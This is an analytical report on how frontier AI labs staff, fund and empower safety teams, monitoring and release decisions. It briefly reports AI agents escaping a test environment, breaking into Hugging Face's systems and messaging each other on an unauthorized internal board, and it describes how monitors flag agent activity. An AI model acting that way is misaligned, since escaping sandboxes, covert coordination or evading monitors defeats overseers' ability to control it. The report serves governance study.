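Safety staff who work inside a development team hear about a new model while engineers can still change how they train it. The ethics workers interviewed at technology companies often heard much later. An embedded tester knows the schedule because she works to it too, and she may sit next to the engineer who can fix a problem.

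But an embedded tester's boss also has to deliver the model. How much this matters probably depends on how long the hazard takes to fix. Suppose that independent testers find half of all serious hazards because they see the model late, and that 90% of their findings reach the decision-makers without being played down. Embedded testers find 80% of the hazards. If the fix takes a week of retraining, their manager has little reason to play down a finding, and 90% get through. If it takes a three-month delay, perhaps only 40% do. The table shows the chance that the decision-makers learn of a hazard under these invented numbers.

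| | Hazard with a cheap fix | Hazard that requires a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testers | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| Embedded testers | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |

Embedding does better when the fix is easy and worse when the fix requires a delay. With other numbers, it could do better or worse in both cases. But if most problems are easy to fix, a lab that embeds its testers may see its safety record improve while it becomes less likely to hear about the few hazards that matter most.

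A lab can try to get both benefits by embedding most of its testers and keeping a small group, with its own budget and a reporting line to the board, outside the research division. That group could repeat some of the tests and privately ask embedded staff what they had reported. The lab would pay for some work twice, and the outside group would still need engineers to give it access.

### OpenAI puts safety under research

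OpenAI moved toward embedding in July 2026. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. His work had included alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities. Saachi Jain took over from him while the company looked for a permanent successor.

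It isn't clear that Heidecke left because of the merger, since PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) described a wider shake-up of OpenAI's leadership.

Sina's *OpenAI安全系统负责人据悉将离职* (2026) reports that the reorganization was meant to integrate the safety and research teams. A defender of embedding might argue that safety staff can now influence how researchers train a model instead of testing it when it is nearly finished, and that one executive can order a fix without negotiating with another department. An executive with "safety" in her title would also find it hard to say that a hazard was someone else's responsibility.

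The objection is that Glaese now has to weigh safety against research progress herself. If she decides that a worrying result doesn't justify a delay, the chief executive may never learn that her staff disagreed.

The change may have been smaller than it looked. Stan also reported that OpenAI had already put its safety organization under a research lead once in the previous two years. To judge what the July memo changed, an outsider would need to know whom Heidecke answered to in June.

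The memo doesn't by itself change who decides on releases either. But if most members of the internal safety group that advises on releases now work for Glaese, the group's recommendations will be less independent than OpenAI's safety framework suggests.

If the critics are right, fewer of OpenAI's releases should change because of a finding that is burdensome to act on, and outside researchers should more often discover serious hazards after release that the company had missed or played down. If the defenders are right, test reports should show that testing started earlier and that engineers fixed more problems through training, and outsiders should find serious hazards less often. Both theories predict fewer open disputes between safety staff and researchers, so a year with few of them at OpenAI would not be evidence for either. Models released in the autumn of 2026 are a poor test because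 researchers had probably begun work on many of them before the merger.

### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose

Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind seems to have published who sets the pay and tasks of its safety staff, so it is hard to say whether OpenAI's arrangement is unusual. They have mostly described the top of their reporting structures, and the accounts below date from 2022 to 2024.

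Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove some of the company's directors, and the board must approve changes to the company's safety framework. A reporting line to that board might be more useful than one to an ordinary board, because investors don't choose all of its members. Anthropic also had a team that stress-tested its alignment work, and Schuett compared the team's role to part of what technically skilled internal auditors might do. None of this shows how a tester could get a finding to the directors if their manager dismissed it.

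Google DeepMind had a Responsibility and Safety Council, which according to Schuett worked mostly to uphold the company's AI principles. Its parent company, Alphabet, has internal auditors, which labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic did not seem to have. But Schuett found that auditors at large technology companies often neglected the risks AI poses to society, so Alphabet's auditors may never have looked at Google DeepMind's models.

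Either company could clear up much of this by naming the executive who sets its testers' pay and the lowest-ranking executive responsible for both testing and launches. This would reveal no trade secrets and would let outsiders see when the arrangement changed.

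## Following the money and the computing power

Even a head of safety who reports directly to the board needs the resources to test a model. Her team has three budgets: salaries, computing power, and the time between receiving the model and its launch. Outsiders usually learn only the team's headcount, which reflects the salary budget.

Safety teams often run short of computing power, or compute, before they run short of people. Researchers can answer many questions about a large model only by running it thousands of times or by training altered versions of it. To learn whether a new training method makes a model more deceptive, for example, they may have to train one model with the method and another without it. These experiments use the same chips that the lab needs to train its next product and serve its customers, so each large experiment takes compute away from a team that earns money.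 The shortage mainly affects alignment researchers and dangerous-capability testers, because policy advisers can do most of their work on a laptop.

### Two teams of fifty

Suppose two labs each give 50 testers four weeks with a new model before its release. One team has 1,000 chips and the other has 10,000. Four weeks is 672 hours, so the teams have 672,000 and 6.72 million chip-hours. Each team also has 1,000 working days (50 people for 20 days). The table shows one way they could use their chip-hours and working days. All the amounts in it are invented.

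| Work | Chip-hours each time | Working days each time | Team with 1,000 chips | Team with 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the standard tests on one version of the model | 40,000 | 20 | 5 times | 10 times |
| Train the model to stop refusing requests, then test what it can do | 200,000 | 60 | 2 times | 6 times |
| Train in a fix and check that it works | 400,000 | 60 | – | 4 times |
| Repeat part of the training without suspect data, to find a fault's cause | 2,000,000 | 150 | – | Once |
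| **Chip-hours used** | | | **600,000** | **5.2 million** |
| **Working days used** | | | **220** | **950** |

The team with 1,000 chips has used almost all its compute but less than a quarter of its working days, so hiring 50 more testers would hardly help. It could check one fix if it gave up four of its five standard runs and one of its two tests without refusals. It can't look for a fault's cause, because that experiment needs three times the team's whole compute budget. The other team has chip-hours to spare but is almost out of working days, so more testers would help.

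If a chip-hour costs $2.50, the larger compute budget comes to $16.8 million and the smaller one to $1.7 million. If a tester costs the lab $1 million a year, each team's salaries for the four weeks come to about $3.8 million. An outsider who compared the salaries would think the labs were making the same effort.

Extra chips don't always let a safety team fix a problem before launch. If training the model to correct a hazard takes ten days and checking the result takes another five, a team that finds the hazard on day 20 can't finish before a launch on day 28. The lab then has to postpone the launch, use a quicker remedy such as a filter, or release the model with the fault.

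### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes the company's commitment to give the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The promise therefore covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how to calculate its share. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the rest in the fourth year.

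These readings differ a great deal, and all of them shrink as a company grows. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at about threefold a year. If its compute grew at the same rate, the team would have received these shares of everything OpenAI had:

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
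|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Even on the most generous reading of the promise, the team would get less than 1% of OpenAI's compute by the fourth year. Anyone who remembered the promise as a fifth of the company's compute would have expected far more.

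About ten months after the announcement, half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it had never received close to 20% of the 2023 amount. OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly reviews of compute budgets. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

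Five of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman and then took him back. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work, which left the team without the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. The team still had about 25 people at the end, so a headcount would not have revealed the shortage.

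OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The four years had barely begun, so under the third reading OpenAI could still have kept its promise, but it dissolved the team in May 2024. That August, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. This promise replaced a named team with a category that OpenAI can define for itself. The company doesn't seem to have published figures that would let anyone check either promise.

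Resources provided in the fourth year would probably also have been worth less than the same amount in the first. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its compute among customers, safety research and research on more capable models. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75% to 51%, or from an assumed 25% to 14%. The size of the benefit depends on Gan's assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results. But safety knowledge can reduce the danger from a new capability only if researchers have it by the time the capability arrives.

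### What OpenAI's monitoring costs

In August 2026 OpenAI published another 20% figure, unrelated to the earlier promise. It had paused some training and expanded its automated monitoring after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Readers of The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, might conclude that the company now used a fifth of its compute to monitor its models.

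OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the cost as "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting it through training. OpenAI required the monitoring for two kinds of work:

- reinforcement learning (training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success) and tests, if they involve tools and a model at least as capable as its Sol model
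- any other use of tools by Astra, a newer model that OpenAI thought might be dangerously good at hacking

A spokesperson described the 20% as a cost of internal research, according to The Next Web.

Converting the figure to a share of all OpenAI's compute requires multiplying it by the fraction of compute that is monitored inference, which OpenAI's post doesn't give. If that fraction is a tenth, monitoring takes 2% of the total, and if it is half, monitoring takes 10%.

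赵, in *“AI安全”的市场意义*, reports a much higher estimate from the bank Barclays, whose analysts expect monitoring to add 18% to the whole industry's computing costs in 2027. They assume that labs will monitor about $219 billion of $246 billion in compute, including all the inference they do for customers. That would be much broader monitoring than OpenAI described.

Restricting dangerous work doesn't automatically free compute for safety either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after the company tightened security around Astra, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Increased allocation to reinforcement learning on other models offset about 85% of that drop.

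### When AI systems do the safety work

The first stages of OpenAI's monitoring system use very little human labor. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every word or word fragment it produces, and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators that examine what the model did and why. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff in safety, security and research, who are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

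No realistic number of employees could read everything these models do, so more chips and better detectors will raise the chance of finding a problem far more than extra reviewers would. People are still needed to investigate what the detectors flag. If the system raises 40 serious alarms in a night and the staff on duty can investigate only ten, they will have to pause a lot of harmless work or leave some alarms unchecked.

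AI systems also do a growing share of the research. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of an AI agent's running time) for every human workday. The company wrote that an automated researcher could also do safety and alignment research. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it was delegating more and more of AI development to AI systems, and by its own estimate Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026). These figures cover AI research as a whole, so they don't measure how much help safety researchers get.

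A safety team of 50 that used agents at OpenAI's average rate would have 155 agent-workdays a day in addition to its own 50 workdays. Running time is a poor measure of useful work, so the team would not get the work of 205 people. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The researchers building more capable models also have agents, so the safety team may only be keeping up with them.

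Agents also make the amount of work a safety team of a given size can do depend more on compute. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000. For 50 people working 250 days a year, $600 a day comes to $7.5 million and $7,000 a day comes to $87.5 million, which may be more than the team's pay. If two labs each have 50 safety staff, one team could have more than ten times as much help from agents as the other.

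Agents that run on the same model are likely to miss the same hazards, just as colleagues who share tools and training are. Using a copy of a model to test it is especially unreliable if the model has learned to hide a fault.

Even evaluators with unusual access can share little of what they see. The nonprofit METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other AI developers. Outsiders therefore can't check much of the basis for METR's conclusions.

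### A flat budget at TD Bank

A budget that stays flat while the work grows can be a sign of coming failure. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to US charges that included conspiracy to commit money laundering, and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. US prosecutors said an internal rule, which staff called the "flat cost paradigm", kept budgets from rising each year even though the bank's profits and risks were growing. The bank spent less on its American anti-money-laundering controls in the 2021 fiscal year than in 2018, while a backlog of suspicious cases built up.

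From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank did not run 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, through its automated checks. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. Prosecutors noted that parts of the program had looked adequate on paper.

The link between the money and the failure is fairly direct, since the bank needed to pay for new checks as customers adopted new ways of sending money. But prosecutors bring cases against banks whose controls failed, so a bank that held its budget flat and stayed out of trouble would not appear in court. Most outsiders also learned of the rule only from the guilty plea, so the trend could have warned the bank's directors and supervisors but not an ordinary investor.

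The equivalent of the 92% at a lab is the share of risky activity that nobody monitors. OpenAI acknowledged that before the summer of 2026 it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered all training and inference with tools.

### Facebook's $13 billion

After the Wall Street Journal reported on Facebook's internal research into the harm its products did, the company defended itself in September 2021 by saying it had 40,000 people working on safety and security and had spent more than $13 billion on them and their technology since 2016. That was roughly 4% of its revenue from the start of 2016 to the middle of 2021, which was about $336 billion.

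Critics mostly accepted the totals and asked where the money had gone. Frances Haugen, the former employee who leaked the research, told the US Senate that her counter-espionage team could handle only a third of the cases it knew about. The New York Times reported from the leaked documents that 87% of Facebook's budget for time spent classifying misinformation was for the United States, although North America had about 10% of daily users. Facebook replied that the figure was incomplete because it excluded outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked elsewhere.

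Both sides could be right, because $13 billion can pay for a lot of useful moderation in English and still leave a country with hardly any moderators who read its language. The 40,000 figure also combined employees with contractors, and moderators with engineers and security staff. A user in Ethiopia would have learned more from the number of moderators who read Amharic.

TD Bank's budget was more informative because prosecutors could compare what the bank spent on one task with how much that task had grown. Facebook's critics had only partial information for that comparison.

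### What investors can read

US rules require publicly traded companies to report what they spend on research and development, but not how much of that goes to safety. A lab can include the pay of both its alignment researchers and the people who train its models in that one figure.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October and amended it in November. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the amendment lists $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, about 12 times that of a year earlier. These figures help estimate how much safety work the company has to do, since a business that has grown twelvefold probably has many more users and abusive accounts to deal with, but they don't show how much it spends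 on safety.

Anthropic also warns in the filing about AI speeding up the company's research. It wrote that it "may imminently meet" its safety framework's definition of dramatic acceleration, which Rijo says could trigger extra safety rules. Investors may therefore learn about some safety costs because those costs threaten profits.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading of the filing that the company was playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. That may reflect its priorities or just what investors like to hear. A lab has reason to emphasize its safety work to legislators and its low costs to shareholders, so the tone of its statements to either group is weak evidence of its priorities.

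OpenAI's accounts are not yet public. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it had filed for a share sale by June 2026 but was now expected to go public in 2027, and US companies can keep their draft filings confidential until shortly before the sale. SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, went public in June, but its accounts are unlikely to show what xAI spends on safety staff. xAI had only two to four of them at the last counts, and they would cost a few million dollars a year, far too little to need a separate line.

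### Ratios worth computing

Anthropic has disclosed a more useful ratio outside its securities filings. In September 2026 it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which broke down its compute use. Safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The figure covers one week and uses the company's own definition of safety. It can't be compared with OpenAI's 20% because it is a share of research compute.

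An outsider can turn the 6% into a rough amount of money. Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. If research used between a quarter and three quarters of that, and the July week was typical, safety work received $150 million to $450 million of compute in three months. Two hundred safety staff at $1 million a year each would cost $50 million over the same period.

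More such figures may follow. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that labs log all their computing work by type and publish the totals. In one of their examples, capabilities research takes 66% of a lab's compute. They think a basic version would be too easy to manipulate, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of all compute, that is accurate enough to check a capabilities share of 66%, but the error could be as large as all the compute a lab uses for safety.

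As of December 2026, an outsider can compute only a few of the ratios that matter.

| Ratio | What is public | When a fall is a bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Safety share of research compute | Anthropic, for one week | If the amount of compute also falls, or a promised share goes unpaid |
| Share of risky work under monitoring | OpenAI's rules, but no percentage | Nearly always |
| Cost of monitoring, relative to the work monitored | OpenAI, roughly 20% | Only if detection gets worse, since detectors may have become cheaper |
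| Testers per major release | The releases, but rarely the number of testers | If agents haven't taken over enough of the testing |
| Safety spending as a share of revenue | Revenue for companies that publish accounts | If users and abuse have grown with revenue |

A lab's safety budget can grow even as its share of the total falls. By You's estimate, Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year. If its compute grew as fast and the safety share fell from 6% to 3% in a year, safety researchers would still have twice as much as before. That may be enough for alignment research, because studying how models learn to deceive doesn't take more work when a lab gains customers. It would not be enough for monitoring, because a lab that runs four times as many agents has about four times as many actions to check.

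Cuts are usually more informative than increases. A lab that wants to look responsible has reason to announce a bigger safety budget, and may relabel existing work to get one, but it gains nothing by pretending to have cut safety. If a lab reports a ratio for a year and then stops, outsiders have reason to ask whether the ratio fell.

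## Finding out who can stop a release

A safety team with enough chips and time may prove that a model is dangerous, but the lab can still release it. The team usually has no right to stop a launch, so an outsider needs to find out who does. The best public source is normally the lab's safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frameworks of 12 companies. All 12 had some way of holding the company to its rules, such as board oversight, but only nine set conditions for halting a deployment.

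A framework can promise to halt a dangerous release without naming anyone who may order the halt. Six questions help to find the gaps:

- Who tests the model?
- Who recommends what to do about the results?
- Who decides whether to release it?
- Who can override that decision?
- Who else hears about it, and when?
- What happens if the launch date arrives before the test results?

The verb that describes a person's role in a release can show whether they have the power to stop it. Someone who "approves" a release can stop it by refusing. Someone who "reviews" or "oversees" it may only be able to object, and someone whom the company "notifies" may not hear about it until after the release. A passive verb can leave out who decides. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, provides that a model with acceptable remaining risks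 "may be approved" for further development, but doesn't specify by whom. It refers readers to an appendix of an older document, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for details of who decides on releases.

The last question is easy to overlook. Suppose the tester working on the virus problem needs until Monday and the launch is scheduled for Friday. If the lab forbids any release without a finished test, the launch is delayed until she finishes. If the model goes out unless somebody objects, customers will have had it for three days by the time her result arrives.

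### The answers at five labs

OpenAI's column in the table follows the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was on the way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the April 2025 version on September 1, and no replacement seems to have appeared by December. Anthropic's column follows version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. The other three columns follow 2025 frameworks that the companies have since updated.

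| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Its own teams, sometimes with outside experts | Its own subject experts | Its own teams | Its own teams | Its own staff, largely with benchmarks |
| Who recommends? | Safety Advisory Group | The experts who draft its risk report | Whoever writes the case that the model is safe | Reviewers from several disciplines | Unclear |
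| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A "corporate governance body" | A leadership team | Unclear |
| Who can override? | The board's Safety and Security Committee | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in special cases | Unclear | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Who else hears? | The same committee | The board, the trust and at least 200 employees | Possibly governments, if a grave risk remains | Unclear | Possibly the authorities, in an emergency |
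| What if tests are late? | OpenAI has treated a model as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out | No general rule that the launch must wait | No general release of a model over a threshold until the governance body agrees | Leaders can ask for more tests | Unclear |

Any company's board can overrule or dismiss its chief executive, so the fourth row lists only powers that the documents spell out.

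### Advice that leaders can reject

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from different parts of the company. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reads one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, judges the remaining risk, and recommends whether to deploy. OpenAI's leadership can then approve or reject the recommendation. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index told the company to remove leadership's power to override the group.

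OpenAI's published descriptions of the arrangement give little justification for it. A defender could argue that one person should be responsible for the whole decision, including benefits and legal duties that the advisory group may not consider. But the chief executive is also under the most pressure to keep to a launch date. Giving the group a veto would help only if its members could use it without losing their seats. If the chief executive can replace them, they may start recommending whatever he is likely to accept.

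The reviewers couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. They asked for clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit. Google has several councils that might count as the framework's "corporate governance body". One of them may well have stopped a release, but an outsider can't tell whether it could do so when executives want to launch.

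xAI's problem is more basic. The reviewers found no procedure that connects a crossed threshold to a deployment decision, so a test could show that a model is too dangerous by xAI's own standard and nothing would have to follow. The framework's wording had already left room for this. In a passage that METR quotes, xAI introduces its thresholds and procedures as ones that it "may utilize".

Meta's 2025 framework commits the company to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and nothing can reduce the risk. The reviewers wanted a way to audit whether Meta follows the framework. They also thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but weakened because the company was actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Employees who see that enforcement may hesitate to report a broken commitment.

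For governance and accountability, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Each grade averages the opinions of seven reviewers and also covers company structure and whistleblowing, so it isn't an estimate of how likely a company is to stop a dangerous release.

### Two signatures at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive shares the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer also has to approve relevant development and deployment decisions and make sure the work has enough resources. Either could presumably block a release by refusing to sign. The policy doesn't cover what happens if they disagree, or who appoints the officer. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took the post in 2024. A scientist that senior understands the models but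 also has research goals that a delay would set back.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision after the two have made it. The board and the Trust have to approve it only if "marginal risk" plays a major role, meaning that Anthropic justifies going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the danger from its rivals' models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research center on AI governance, describes the trigger as a decision "partly based" on such an argument, but the policy's wording sets a higher bar. The two decision-makers are probably also the first to judge whether they need approval.

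Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what other companies did. In February 2026 the company replaced this commitment with plans it expects to achieve alone and recommendations it would follow only if others did too. It argued that if a careful lab paused while others continued, the least careful labs would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute told Anthropic to reverse the change.

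Anthropic's argument is plausible for a lab whose pause nobody would copy, but every lab can use it, and if they all do, none will pause. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to delay if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, or that all its main competitors have strong protections and it does not. However, Anthropic itself would judge whether either condition holds.

The policy's timetable also does little to delay a launch. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, not with each model. It has to publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model to the public. If it decides that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish one. Outside reviewers get a risk report within a week of the board receiving it and then have 30 days to comment, so their comments will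 usually come after the company has made its decision.

Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, and at least one of the executives who receive these reports must not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets a summary every quarter. Anonymous reporting lets a tester bypass her manager if the company skipped a required step, but it helps her less if she and her manager disagree about what a result means.

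At least 200 Anthropic employees must be able to read the full risk report. Before July, all staff with regular clearance could read it, but Anthropic decided that a growing company needed to keep some material within a smaller group. These employees, who don't have to work on safety, can object if the public version leaves out something important.

### OpenAI's agreement with two attorneys general

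A company can rewrite its own framework. OpenAI can't do that with the promises it made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to decide whether to object when it restructured in October 2025. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows the restructuring, they obtained 20 concessions. The most important ones concern OpenAI's safety decisions:

- Directors of the for-profit corporation may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security.
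- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the corporation. It can require measures to reduce risk, including halting the release of a model.
- The corporation must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission.
- Within a year, at least one director besides Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, must sit only on the nonprofit's board.

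Some of this was already company practice. OpenAI (2025) had described the committee as able to delay a release until the company resolved any safety concerns. OpenAI's board created that power and could have withdrawn it, but the company's agreements with two state governments now require it. The Preparedness Framework predates the agreements and gives the committee only "oversight" of leadership's decisions, so anyone who read the framework alone would underestimate the committee's power.

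Kolter testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, so it has used its authority at least a little. But OpenAI hasn't published how it defines a "safety and security" decision, so outsiders don't know how far the committee's power extends. That power may cover a public launch but not a risky experiment inside the company.

The committee's members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff to help them oversee the corporation, although it had hired people to give away money. If the nonprofit had no oversight staff, then OpenAI's roughly 200 safety staff all work for the corporation that the committee is supposed to oversee.

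Suppose, to use invented numbers, that OpenAI's leaders accept half of the advisory group's recommendations to hold a model back. If the committee hears about half of the rejected recommendations and reverses half of those rejections, 62.5% of all the recommendations take effect. If it hears about all the rejected ones and still reverses half, 75% take effect. A few people with access to the advisory group's files could make that difference without the lab adding any testers.

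An incident in July 2026 shows how uncertain the committee's information is. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages on an unauthorized internal board since May. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

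The group also reported in September that OpenAI had not yet named the second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. The company had appointed two new directors, but they served on both boards, and each ran a business that was an OpenAI customer.

### What European and American rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to regulating safety staffing. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

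Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. The executive who supports and monitors risk management can't also run activities that create the risk, such as research or product development. That seems to rule out Mia Glaese, who is in charge of both research and safety at OpenAI. The company's Frontier Governance Framework doesn't name anyone for the role. It makes an Irish subsidiary responsible for complying with the code and that subsidiary's board responsible for overseeing severe risks.

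The code also requires the company's management to check whether these people have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power, but it gives no figure for what counts as appropriate. The European regulator can ask a company for details, but the public gets at most a summary of the framework.

California's law on safety frameworks, SB 53, requires each framework to describe the company's internal governance and how the company reviews risks before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house. The law doesn't require that anyone in particular have a veto, so a lab could comply by truthfully describing a process in which the chief executive decides everything.

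Companies therefore have reason to promise less in the document that the law covers. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI could face penalties for breaking its Frontier Governance Framework, and considers that document weaker than the older Preparedness Framework. For example, the Preparedness Framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a threshold, while the Frontier Governance Framework does not. OpenAI explains that the newer document shows how it meets baseline legal requirements, while the older one covers practices that go further. That explanation is reasonable, but it may mean that the stronger promises are harder to enforce.

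SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. Its whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A biology tester clearly qualifies, but a training engineer who happens to notice the virus problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Classifying someone as safety staff can therefore affect their legal protection as well as the headcount.

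New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers internal governance. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. The act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York depend on the state's general labor law for protection.

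None of these rules requires a lab to publish how many safety staff it has. As far as the public accounts show, the conditions set by the attorneys general don't either. OpenAI's corporation must publish a yearly report on its mission, and Not For Private Gain asked for that report to include specific numbers for the committee's staff and funding.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the information behind them, because some of it could help criminals or competitors. Anthropic therefore lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions about the risks.

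EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received company equipment and workspace. OpenAI followed in November with four organizations. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which are to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives terms that are more restrictive than METR's at Anthropic. The table also includes Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's earlier review of Anthropic, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

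| | METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report | METR inside Anthropic, October | Transluce inside OpenAI, from December |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluators see | One internal report | Internal tools and information, much as an employee would | A few models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| What the company can keep out of print | Anything, including the whole review | Non-public information | Non-public information, and all results on models in use only inside OpenAI |
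| What the evaluators can disclose about the limits | That Anthropic had a veto and removed nothing | Whether their findings depended on what Anthropic removed | What access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected their conclusions |

Anthropic could have vetoed the whole August review but removed nothing from it. By October it had given up the veto, yet it heavily redacted METR's assessment. The new terms aren't necessarily worse, because reviewers with an employee's access learn more trade secrets than reviewers who read one report, so better access tends to produce more redactions. METR could at least publish a table of the important evidence it was and wasn't able to discuss. It also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader with the full file might still be unsure.

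Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both labs had sought considerable control over what evaluators publish because they worried about revealing trade secrets. The concern is real, since rivals read these reports, but it also gives the labs a convenient reason to withhold embarrassing findings, which may contain trade secrets.

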